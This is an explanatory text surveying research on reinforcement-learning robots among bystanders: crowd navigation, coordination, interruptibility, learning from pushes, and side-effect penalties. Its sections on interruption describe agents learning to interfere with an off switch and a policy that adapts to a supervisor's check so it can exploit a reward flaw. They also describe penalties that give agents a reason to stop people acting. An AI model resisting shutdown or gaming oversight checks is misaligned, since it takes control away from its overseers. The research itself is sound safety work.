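A robot that trains with a mixed crowd but cannot tell people apart has to treat them all alike. If half of them step aside in the example above, the detour is still the robot's best choice for everyone. Santjoko and colleagues therefore built a robot that estimates whether each pedestrian is reacting to it. Their method, reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation, has three stages of training.

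They begin with a cautious policy that Yao and colleagues' method produced among people who ignore the robot, and freeze its parameters, θ₀. Next, they let the robot practise among reactive people and learn a set of corrections, Δθ, to parts of the network. Finally, they train a separate network to judge from recent movements how likely each pedestrian is to be reactive. The simulator supplies the correct labels for this stage. When the robot is running, its parameters are

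θ = θ₀ + κΔθ

where κ is between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the robot uses the cautious policy, and at κ = 1 it applies the corrections in full.

In the standard version, κ is a weighted average of the estimates for the people nearby. A person at distance d and angle ψ from the robot's heading has the weight

w = (1 − d/5) × cos(ψ/2)

with d in metres, and anyone more than five metres away has no weight. Suppose one person is a metre straight ahead and has a 10% chance of being reactive, while another is four metres straight ahead and has a 90% chance. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so κ is 0.26. A plain average would give 0.5, and the robot would rely too much on help from the person further away.

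Santjoko and colleagues tested the estimator in five kinds of crowd: all reactive, none reactive, a random mixture, separate groups of each, and a mixture in which each person had a 5% chance of switching at every step. It was right 84.78% of the time on average, 12.62 percentage points better than an older Bayesian method, even though only the older method is given each pedestrian's goal. Accuracy fell to 77% when people kept switching. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, it was 73%, compared with 69% for the older method. Guessing would score 50% on that measure, so a robot on a real pavement would misjudge many people.

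They then compared four robots over 1,250 runs in each kind of crowd. Averaging the five crowds gives these results, with path lengths for successful runs only:

| Robot | Success | Collisions | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with people who ignore it | 98.4% | 1.6% | 16.2 m |
| Trained with people who react | 81.2% | 18.8% | 11.2 m |
| Trained with all five crowds | 96.5% | 3.3% | 14.6 m |
| Adapts to estimated reactivity | 96.0% | 4.0% | 13.5 m |

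The adaptive robot's success rate is 14.88 points higher than that of the robot trained only with reactive people, but that robot is the weakest baseline. Compared with the cautious robot, the adaptive one took paths 17% shorter and had 2.4 times as many collisions. Its user gets a shorter journey while pedestrians are involved in more collisions, so a success rate near 96% doesn't show which robot is better for pedestrians.

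In trials with a physical robot and simulated pedestrians, the adaptive version succeeded in all 30 runs, and the version trained with reactive people succeeded in 23. Santjoko and colleagues gave the robot the correct label for each pedestrian, so the trials tested the adaptation but not the estimator. The adaptive robot leaves less room for people who give way, as the merging car does among timid drivers.

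### Limiting how far a plan may count on people

Moder, Adhisaputra and Pauli (2024), in *Navigating the Human Maze*, put a price on expecting people to move. Their robot plans ahead with a predictor that learned from videos of real crowds. It samples 800 possible plans, predicts how the people nearby would respond to each, and moves according to an average that favours the plans with the highest scores. An earlier version of the predictor did not give the simulated people goals of their own, and the robot could exploit their predicted reactions even when these sent people on long detours. Moder and colleagues now give each simulated person a destination and add a social influence reward to the score:

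−Σ_k ‖S̄_k − S_k‖

Here S_k is where person k would be at the end of the planning period, 4.8 seconds ahead, if the robot followed the plan. S̄_k is her predicted position at that time when the robot's plan is not taken into account. If a plan leaves one person 0.6 metres from where she would otherwise have been and another 0.2 metres, the reward is −0.8. The robot loses no reward if someone steps aside but is back on course within 4.8 seconds. Moder and colleagues intended this, because they did not want to penalise plans that barely affect people's ability to get where they are going.

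With this reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 89.4% of runs, compared with 88.5% without it, a small difference. The robot replaced one pedestrian in recorded scenes, and the others followed their recorded paths whatever it did. The test could therefore reveal when the robot had counted on too much room, but not whether real people would have had to move less, which is the reward's main benefit. A predictor that assumed people would not react to anyone reached 92.7%, as one would expect when the people are recordings. When Moder and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward, the robot used the same predictions to interrupt people deliberately.

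### Training with copies and training with imitations

A designer can avoid modelling people by letting the agent practise with copies of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. But Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that it works much less well when the agent has to cooperate with people.

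Two small games illustrate how a human's mistakes affect an agent differently in competition and cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the best possible opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on the best possible partner and expects 8 points, but gets 1 if the human makes a mistake. Copies of an agent that train together can also settle on routines that make no sense to anybody else.

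Carroll and colleagues ran their experiments in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The cooks are partners, not bystanders, but they still get in each other's way. As an alternative to self-play, the researchers trained a model to imitate human players, using about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, and then trained an agent to cook with that model.

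Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the imitation scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction. They often bumped into anyone going the other way until that person gave way. The agent that had trained with the imitation usually adapted to the person's route when it was carrying onions, but when it was carrying a plate to the pot, it kept to the shorter route even if someone was in the way.

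The problem is worse than the scores suggest, because people adapted to the agents. Some learned which corner a self-play agent always used and kept out of it, so the soup arrived on time only because the human had adjusted. The imitation could not adapt, so an agent that trained with it could not learn how people change their habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitations of the *Overcooked* players also missed some of the ways people had divided the cooking and delivering. An agent may therefore do well with an imitation and still fail with some of the people the imitation was based on.

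Since 2019, researchers have replaced the single training partner with a varied group. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 partners who differ in style and skill, and tests the agent with others it has never met. *PopGen* (2026) shows why the partners must really differ. Agents trained through self-play or an older population-based method scored nothing with their worst partners in *Overcooked*, because most of the training partners these methods generated specialised in fetching onions. An agent trained with PopGen's partners did whichever job the other cook left undone. Average results improved little beyond four partners, so a small group can be enough if its members really differ, at least in a kitchen this simple.

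In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), practice with varied, imperfect partners helped agents coordinate with the 40 people who played with them. The researchers also counted collisions per delivery, a measure closer to a bystander's concerns than the score is. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied surroundings and includes a test with 73 people. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training across many kitchens might force agents to learn more general habits.

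### When a less realistic model trains a better policy

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with more realistic imitations of people produces better agents. They built eight models of motorway drivers. Three followed rules fitted to recordings from German motorways, three were neural networks that imitated the recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. For each model, they trained a self-driving car to go fast and avoid crashes among drivers of that type. They then tested each car among all eight types, using models fitted to separate recordings. They did the same with six models of a person handing over an object.

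The rule-based drivers almost never crashed, while the imitations crashed in 45% to 63% of simulations and the random drivers in more than 90%. Yet cars trained among the imitations still did fairly well among rule-based drivers, while cars trained among rule-based drivers often did badly among the imitations. Training with the same type of driver used in the test was not always best. Among drivers that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, one of the rule-based types, a car trained with that type earned an average reward of 26.9, less than cars from five of the other seven training groups.

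Jiang and colleagues suggest that the imitations' mistakes gave the cars useful practice with difficult situations. Cars that trained among random drivers did poorly, so the mistakes had to occur within otherwise recognisable driving to be useful.

The researchers also checked whether the usual measures of realism could identify the best model to train with. They scored each measure from 0, if the model it ranked highest produced the best policy, to 1, if that model produced the worst. No measure was reliable across both tasks. One measure, which averages how closely a model matches people on features such as speed and acceleration, scored 0.00 for driving and 1.00 for handovers. Its top-ranked driver was an imitation model that crashed in 63% of simulations, so a model can match human statistics closely and still drive unlike a person.

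These results do not show that unrealistic people are better for training in general. All the tests used simulated people, and several of the simulated drivers drove very badly, which favours cars that trained with bad drivers. The reward also covered only the car's own speed and safety, so a car could score well by learning to squeeze past erratic drivers, and the results would not show how it affected careful ones.

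### Failures caused by unfamiliar behaviour

A person can disrupt a trained policy without touching the agent or blocking its way. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five robots to load two boxes onto a cart while a simulated human moved about on the far side of a road. Neither could cross the road, so the human was irrelevant to the task. During training the human moved at random, and the robots learned to score nearly the full 6 points. Lim and Soh then trained other simulated humans to make the robots fail. These humans learned to loiter in a small area near the edge of the map, and some robots stopped moving while they were there. The average return fell by as much as 126%, to below zero. Some of these humans also disrupted robots they had not trained against.

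The random human had rarely visited the edge of the map, because someone who picks a new direction at every step mostly undoes her own progress. If she keeps each direction for about ten steps, she typically gets around three times as far from where she started. When Lim and Soh retrained the robots with a human who kept each direction for 5 to 15 steps, the failures disappeared, and no pairing had an average return below 5.27. Lim and Soh are not sure why, since the retrained robots had not learned to ignore the human's position.

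*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) had found a similar weakness in competitive games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, but one trained to exploit the runner's weaknesses won 86% by collapsing into a contorted heap on the floor. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so its losses came from seeing the blocker rather than being physically obstructed.

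Unusual behaviour alone was much less effective in that game, where blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. So strange behaviour does not always defeat a trained policy, and the worst failures may occur only when someone searches for them. People do sometimes search, as the children who tested Robovie's reactions did. Other failures occur without any search. Pohland and colleagues' robot kept unusually far from people who were standing still, and the robots in Yao and colleagues' test failed half the time because people did not step aside.

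### What a training population should contain

A robot that will share pavements with people should train among simulated people, some who make room for it, some who don't, and some who stop making room partway through an encounter. The proportions should vary between runs so that the robot doesn't learn to expect one kind of behaviour, and people who refuse to move should be common enough for the collision penalty to affect what it learns. Other simulated people should stand still, loiter in corners, turn back or walk slowly, and some should be children or wheelchair users. Most should have a destination, because people who move purely at random don't reflect ordinary reasons for walking and leave large parts of the map unvisited.

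Some simulated people should also learn the robot's habits, as real people do, rather than follow a script or a fixed imitation of human behavior. Training a few to make the robot fail would help engineers find weaknesses before the public does. The simulated people used for testing should come from a different generator than those used in training. They should also react to the robot, because recordings cannot show whom it pushed aside. Engineers should then test the robot with real people and measure how long they wait and how often they have to move.

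Training with perfectly realistic simulated people would teach a robot exactly who gives way, and a reward that counts only the robot's own progress would favour exploiting those people rather than respecting them. The simulated people therefore need destinations of their own, and the simulator has to record how much the robot delays them so that a designer can penalise the delay.

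## When the bystander interrupts or pushes the agent itself

The simulated pedestrians could block the robot's path or move out of it, but they never took hold of the robot. Real people press stop buttons, grab robot arms and steer machines elsewhere. Such an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with another. One term in the agent's learning rule largely determines whether training gives it a reason to avoid interruptions.

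### One term in the update

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It often rains, and on half the robot's trips outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

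Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s',a'). Sarsa, an equally simple algorithm, leaves out the maximum:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

In Sarsa, a' is the action the agent actually takes next. If someone forces the robot to stop, the update includes the stop and lowers the estimate for the step that led there. Q-learning uses the best action available in s', whether or not the robot was allowed to take it.

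Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a two-state example, which we can picture as a back room and a busy corridor. Staying in the back room earns 0.9 per step. Moving into the corridor earns 1, and so does carrying on there, but people in the corridor may force the robot to stand still for a step, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, working in the corridor is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the back room is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Now suppose people interrupt half the time. Even if every step after the second earned the full 1, going into the corridor would be worth only

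1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

Sarsa learns this lower value, so the robot stays in the back room. Q-learning still learns a value of 2, so the robot goes back to the corridor no matter how often people stop it there.

The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if people always stop it at the same point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let an interruption take effect only with probability θ, which rises towards 1 during training. One schedule they allow is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, about 7% of attempts to stop the robot would still have no effect, which is a lot for a machine that works near people. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They point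 out that these schedules cover the worst case, in which somebody tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster increase in θ may be enough in practice.

### What goes into the log

Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the action recorded for that step is the one the agent was forced to take. For an interruption in the corridor, the entry must be "stood still, earned 0". If it is "carried on, earned 0", the agent treats the interruption as a property of the corridor and estimates that carrying on there earns only 0.5 on average. Q-learning then prefers the back room too, by the same arithmetic.

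A stop button is easy to log correctly, because its software can record that it has taken over. This is harder when a bystander grabs the robot by its handle. The motors push forward, the robot stays where it is, and the log shows a failed attempt to drive forward. The bystander has become part of the transition rule, like the cook in front of the fridge. Q-learning learns how much she reduces the robot's reward, which gives the robot the same reason to avoid or contain her as if she blocked its path. Orseau and Armstrong say they want an agent that people can interrupt "in the ways specified by the designers", not one that anyone can interrupt at any time. Their guarantee therefore covers the operator's button but may not cover a stranger who grabs the robot.

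### What each algorithm converges to

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem by adding one function to the Markov decision process:

P_A(a|π,s)

Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process specifies the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this probability equals π(a|s), because the agent does whatever its policy selects. If people in a corridor stop a robot half the time, the probability that it stands still there is 0.5 + 0.5π(stand still|corridor). The model also covers worn motors and supervisors who examine the whole policy before they let the agent act.

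Algorithms that give the same result in an ordinary Markov decision process come apart here:

| Algorithm | Policy it leads to | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one for a world without modifications | None to avoid them |
| Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy | The same | None to avoid them |
| Empirical Sarsa, which uses the next action that really happened | One that allows for later modifications but not for the present one | To reach states where modifications cost less |
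| Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward | The best one given the modifications | To reach such states, and to be a policy that triggers fewer modifications |

Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for the first three methods if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof for Empirical Sarsa also requires a stable solution, which does not always exist. For evolution strategies, the table gives the objective that the method optimizes.

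Virtual Sarsa is essentially the repair that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed for Sarsa. It is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns about a different one. Both disregard interruptions, which refutes researchers' earlier suspicion that the on-policy/off-policy distinction explained these differences.

The experiments agree with the theory. In one small gridworld, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal, and the agent could prevent this. In another, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves were modified. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies interfered with the off switch and avoided the whisky. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated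 between strategies at the off switch, probably because the learning rate was fixed. An algorithm that disregards modified actions does so whether they come from a supervisor or from damage the agent has done to itself. An engineer who wants an agent to avoid the whisky and still let itself be stopped therefore has to decide which disturbances to log as forced actions and which to treat as part of the world. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) used a related gridworld in which a simulated human wanders about and occasionally interrupts a Q-learning agent.

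In Langlois and Everitt's third environment, the reward contained a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor checked the policy before allowing it to do the real task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned little because they openly tried to exploit the flaw and the supervisor kept stopping them. Evolution strategies learned a policy adapted to the check and earned the most. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low earners may be preferable, since the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward is wrong.

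These worlds were all tiny. Two of the four algorithms keep agents from resisting interruptions only because they optimise for an imaginary world. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm can be made safe in this way, and they named policy search, the family that includes evolution strategies, as a doubtful case.

### When somebody else gets interrupted

An agent can also learn from interruptions that happen to others. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes. Bob never touches his controls, but his car has to slow down whenever Adam's does. Bob's car therefore has an incentive to drive in ways that make Adam afraid to brake, even though he still has full control of his own car.

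Using Q-learning in both cars does not solve this. Bob's car observes only its own actions, so Adam's braking changes how well those actions seem to work. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and both earn 1 point if they match. If the partner picks 0 half the time when left alone, the agent's estimate for picking 0 is 0.5. If someone forces the partner to pick 1 on half the rounds, the partner picks 0 on only a quarter of all rounds, and the agent's estimate drops to 0.25 even though nobody interrupted the agent itself.

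Two remedies have been proposed. If each agent observes what everyone did and keeps an estimate for every combination of actions, Q-learning is safe again, because a forced action updates only the estimates for combinations that include it. This takes a lot of memory and training when there are many agents. Alternatively, each agent can receive a signal whenever any agent has been interrupted and leave that step out of its training data.

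Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted steps can itself bias learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it does not in their model, where the chance of an interruption depends on the situation at the start of a step and not on how the step turns out. But people often intervene because of how a step is turning out. If a bystander catches the robot's arm only when it is about to hit her, deleting those steps removes the evidence that the movement was dangerous, and the robot will overrate that movement. Someone also has to signal that a step was interrupted. A car maker could flag its own passengers' interventions, but a car has no such flag for a cyclist who bangs on another car's window.

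Adam might also brake on purpose to teach Bob's car something dangerous. El Mhamdi and colleagues observe that the same remedies work against this, because an agent that learns nothing from interruptions cannot learn anything harmful from them.

### Pushes that try to make the robot fail

Learning nothing from interruptions makes sense if the operator has given the agent a correct reward, which Orseau and Armstrong assume at the outset. The robot in the corridor keeps returning because it is rewarded for being there. If people stop it because it is running over their feet, it will still return, and they will have to stop it again every day. The robot could learn something from physical contact, but what it should learn depends on why people touch it.

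Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, studied people who were trying to make a robot fail. A simulated robot arm picked up an object, and a person at a keyboard then tried to pull the object out of its grip with a force in one of six directions. The robot's training signal was

- 0 if it failed to pick up the object
- 1 if it picked up the object and kept hold of it
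- 1 − α if the person pulled the object away

where α sets how much a lost object counts. A grip that holds only until somebody tugs at it is therefore worth less than a firm one. The researchers recruited 25 people and gave each of them one of five objects, for a session of about ten minutes. They told participants to make the robot fail, and did not mention that it was learning.

Afterwards, each trained robot made 50 grasps, and a program applied a random tug after each. These are the averages over the five objects:

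| Training partner | Picked up the object | Still held it after a random tug |
|---|---|---|
| Human adversary | 67% | 47% |
| Simulated adversary | 59% | 47% |
| None | 47% | 26% |

The benefit depended on the object. Training against people raised the rate of successful grasps after a tug from 4% to 40% with the bottle and from 18% to 67% with the stick. Both can be picked up with a poor grip, so a robot that practised alone was under little pressure to learn a better one. With one of the two nuts, training against people made no difference. The human adversaries did not do significantly better than the simulated one, which suggests that the robot benefited from the tugs themselves rather than from any special human insight. One participant stopped using the tugs that were hardest for the robot to resist, apparently to help it. In another test with all five objects, a robot trained against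 one of the researchers for 200 grasps held on after 34% of tugs, compared with 22% for a robot trained against the simulated adversary.

The robot correctly treated these pushes as attacks, because the participants had been told to attack. But the formula has no term for whether a person has good reason to pull, so the same training would work badly for a bystander who pulled at a bag because it was hers or because the gripper had caught her sleeve.

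### Pushes that correct the robot

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), start from the opposite assumption. If somebody pushes a robot arm that is carrying a mug, they take the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. The robot scores a path ξ by measuring a set of features, such as its height above the table or its distance from a laptop, and adding them up with weights θ̂. (These weights have nothing to do with the interruption probability θ.) When a person pushes, the robot bends its planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push to obtain ξ_H, the path she seems to want. It then changes the weights:

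θ̂ ← θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ is the total of each feature along a path. If the planned path scores 5 for distance from the laptop, the bent path scores 7, and α is 0.1, the weight on that feature rises by 0.1 × (7 − 5) = 0.2. The robot immediately plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so it keeps away from the laptop after the person lets go.

Ten people tried this on a real arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and made a different mistake in each: it tilted the cup, lifted it too high above the table, or passed it over a laptop. The participants also used a conventional controller, which gives way under a push like a spring and then returns to the original path. They pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and its movements came closer to the right ones. All three differences were highly significant. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot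 5.1 on average for how well it had understood them and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the conventional controller. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict.

The conventional controller responds to a push as Q-learning responds to an interruption. It gives way but learns nothing, so the person has to push again. The study shows how this burdens people when they are right, but it was designed so that every participant was right. The researchers had shown the participants the correct movement beforehand, all ten had technical backgrounds, and the robot had already been given the two features that mattered.

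### Corrections, accidents and pranks

A push outside the laboratory is harder to interpret, even when it is deliberate. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path and changes its posture. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, found that a robot that learns from every aspect of a push picks up things nobody meant to teach it. They restrict the update to the feature the person was most probably trying to change. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, instead let the person move the laptop while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the laptop can explain the change. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of their models could identify from pushes alone which object mattered, but one could after the researchers moved the laptop. The researchers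 produced these examples themselves and have not yet tested whether ordinary people would teach a robot this way.

Recent systems distinguish deliberate contact from accidents mainly by force. *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching robots by touch, speech and a graphical interface, ignores forces below 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object. This filters out sensor noise and light brushes, but it might also filter out a gentle, deliberate tap, and it would not filter out a person who trips and falls against the arm. MOMO also switches off the robot's collision stop while it is looking for intentional contact, because the stop would otherwise end every lesson. That is reasonable with one trained user in the room, but much less so in a corridor. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) goes further, using a neural network to infer from a brief push both what the operator wants the robot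 to do next and how it should move.

The timing of a correction is another clue. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who could step in at any point in the robot's movement. But people's opinion of the robot affects when they step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that was sorting shapes. Without help, one version would have succeeded on 25% of its attempts and the other on 75%. People tended to withhold corrections that the worse robot needed and were more likely to give the better robot unnecessary ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A robot therefore cannot treat the absence of a correction as approval, especially if it performs badly.

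None of these clues is decisive, but a robot can combine them using Bayes' rule. In an office where 60% of contacts are accidents, 30% are corrections and 10% are pranks, a robot might feel a steady push away from a laptop. If 5% of accidents, 60% of corrections and 20% of pranks feel like that, the three explanations have relative weights of 0.03, 0.18 and 0.02, so the push has a 78% chance of being a correction. In a shopping centre where 50% of contacts are pranks, 40% are accidents and 10% are corrections, the same push has a 33% chance of being a correction. The robot could multiply its update by the probability that the push is a correction.

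Scaling down each update would not be enough to handle the children who blocked Robovie, because a hundred pranks at a third of full strength still move the weights as far as 33 real corrections. The robot would also need to detect that the pushes come from the same few people, or that they contradict one another. It could discard a stranger's correction when the encounter ends. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how far a robot should carry what it has learned into new tasks, but the cautious choice is to carry over little from an unknown person's push.

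### Whose push should count

The update rule treats whoever pushes as the person whose objective the robot ought to have. That is true of a user. If the cook in the shared kitchen shoves the sandwich robot away from the fridge, she is acting on her own objective, and the rule would record her wishes as if they belonged to the resident who ordered the sandwich. The recent papers rarely have to face this. Song and colleagues write about operators, and Wang and colleagues about supervisors. Ngui and colleagues want robots to accept corrections from "the people in their surroundings", which would include the cook, but they do not say whether her corrections should weigh as much as the user's. (Language-model agents raise a similar question when a third party gives them instructions.)

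How the agent responds to a push should depend on what the push is about. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person nudged a robot arm away from an obstacle that the robot's camera could not see. A push like that gives the robot information that is equally useful whoever provides it. If the cook pushes the arm away from her hot pan or her face, she is the authority on the matter. Her push should count at least as much as the user's, because she did not ask for the robot and has no other way to adjust it. If she pushes the bread knife because she likes thinner slices, her push should not change how the robot makes the sandwich.

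A robot often cannot tell these cases apart in the half second it has to respond, but it can give way to anyone at once and decide later what to learn. This makes it easy to obstruct, as pedestrians who step in front of self-driving cars have found, but a robot that first checks whether a person is entitled to push it will sometimes keep pressing against someone it is hurting. The robot should store what it learns in two separate sets of weights, one for how the user wants the task done and one for what bothers the people nearby. With a single set, it must either let strangers change how it makes the sandwich or learn nothing from their pushes, in which case the cook will have to push it away from the fridge again the next day.

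## Side-effect penalties and the incentive to stop other people acting

A robot that learns from pushes finds out what bothers the cook only after it has bothered her. A designer can instead set a penalty in advance for every large change the robot makes outside its task, without listing the changes. These changes are side effects, meaning effects of the agent's actions that its reward does not cover, such as the burnt onions and the locked side room. A general penalty on side effects is attractive for machines that will meet strangers because it doesn't require knowing who the bystander is or what she wants. But a carelessly designed penalty gives the agent a reason to stop people doing ordinary things, such as eating.

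### Task reward minus impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. On each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the current state of the world, and s'_{t+1} is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β sets how much that distance counts. Suppose an agent can save a little time crossing a room by walking through a vase, and has to break three eggs to make an omelette. If each broken object adds 1 to d, β is 5, the short cut is worth 1 and the omelette is worth 50, the agent walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs.

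The designer chooses the measure and the baseline separately. One simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so an agent that must break an egg has no reason to spare anything else. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what the agent can reach from each of the two states. Let R(x;y) be γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the fastest route and γ_r is a discount factor. If y is out of reach, R(x;y) is zero. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the states s in the world:

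d_RR(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Every broken vase puts all the states that contain it out of reach, so a hundred broken vases count for more than one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent n extra reward functions, which may be random, and has it learn a separate estimate Q_i for each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the result as

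R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ is the weight. Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 5 and 3 to a robot that does nothing. If shoving somebody aside would make them worth 5.5 and 2, the average change is 0.75, and the penalty is 0.75λ. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off switch loses nothing. It becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and only a penalty on gains discourages it.

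Both methods treat the cook as part of the state. If the robot injures her, it can no longer reach any state in which she is standing at the stove, so relative reachability falls. The value of a random reward function that depends on where she stands changes too. In one of the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*, a human paces across the agent's route, and the agent removes the human on contact. A standard Q-learning agent walked into the human. The agent with the penalty reached its goal without hitting the human, although nobody had specified that humans matter.

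### The diner and the sushi

People also change the world themselves, often irreversibly, and a side-effect penalty may count those changes as well as the agent's own. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry human at the end eats the sushi if it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can either avoid the belt or step onto the dish's square, which knocks the dish off. Both routes take the same number of steps.

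With no penalty, the agent had no reason to prefer either route, and it left the dish alone most of the time. Its average score was 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means taking the sushi. Adding either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, with the starting state as the baseline, lowered the score to 0. Once the diner has eaten the dish, the agent can't get it back, and the penalty applies no matter who ate it. The agent therefore avoided the penalty by taking the dish before she could eat it.

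The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and reported the best, so none of those weights solved the problem. That makes sense, because even a tiny penalty determines which of two equally long routes the agent takes.

The other two baselines are based on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. The diner eats in both, so her eating adds nothing to the penalty, and agents with either baseline scored close to 1.

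We can reproduce the reversal with two states, "dish there" and "dish eaten". The agent can let the dish go by or hold it back, and nobody can restore it once the diner has eaten it. We set γ_r to 0.9. If the baseline is the starting state, letting her eat makes one of the two states unreachable, so d is 0.5, while holding the dish back gives a d of zero. If the baseline is inaction, letting her eat gives zero, while holding the dish back gives 0.05 because "dish eaten" is one step away instead of being the current state.

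*Conservative Agency* describes a similar test in which the agent can block a pallet moving towards a human. The agent that compared its options with those in the starting state went out of its way to stop the pallet. The standard agent, which had no penalty, left it alone.

### Undoing good work and ignoring delayed harm

The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their tests, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on to be smashed. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalising each action only once, when the agent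 takes it.

These are the results for relative reachability with a discount factor below 1:

| Baseline | What the present is compared with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Agent takes the dish | Agent saves the vase |
| Inaction | The world now, had the agent done nothing since the start | Agent leaves the dish | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
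| Stepwise inaction | The world now, had the agent skipped its last action | Agent leaves the dish | Agent saves the vase |

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise inaction baseline in 2018, but largely the same group argued against it in 2020. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. On the next step, the baseline already includes the open door and the vase's eventual fall. Closing the door would not reduce the agent's penalty, so it leaves the door open. In the older inaction baseline the vase is still intact, which gives the agent a reason to go back and close the door.

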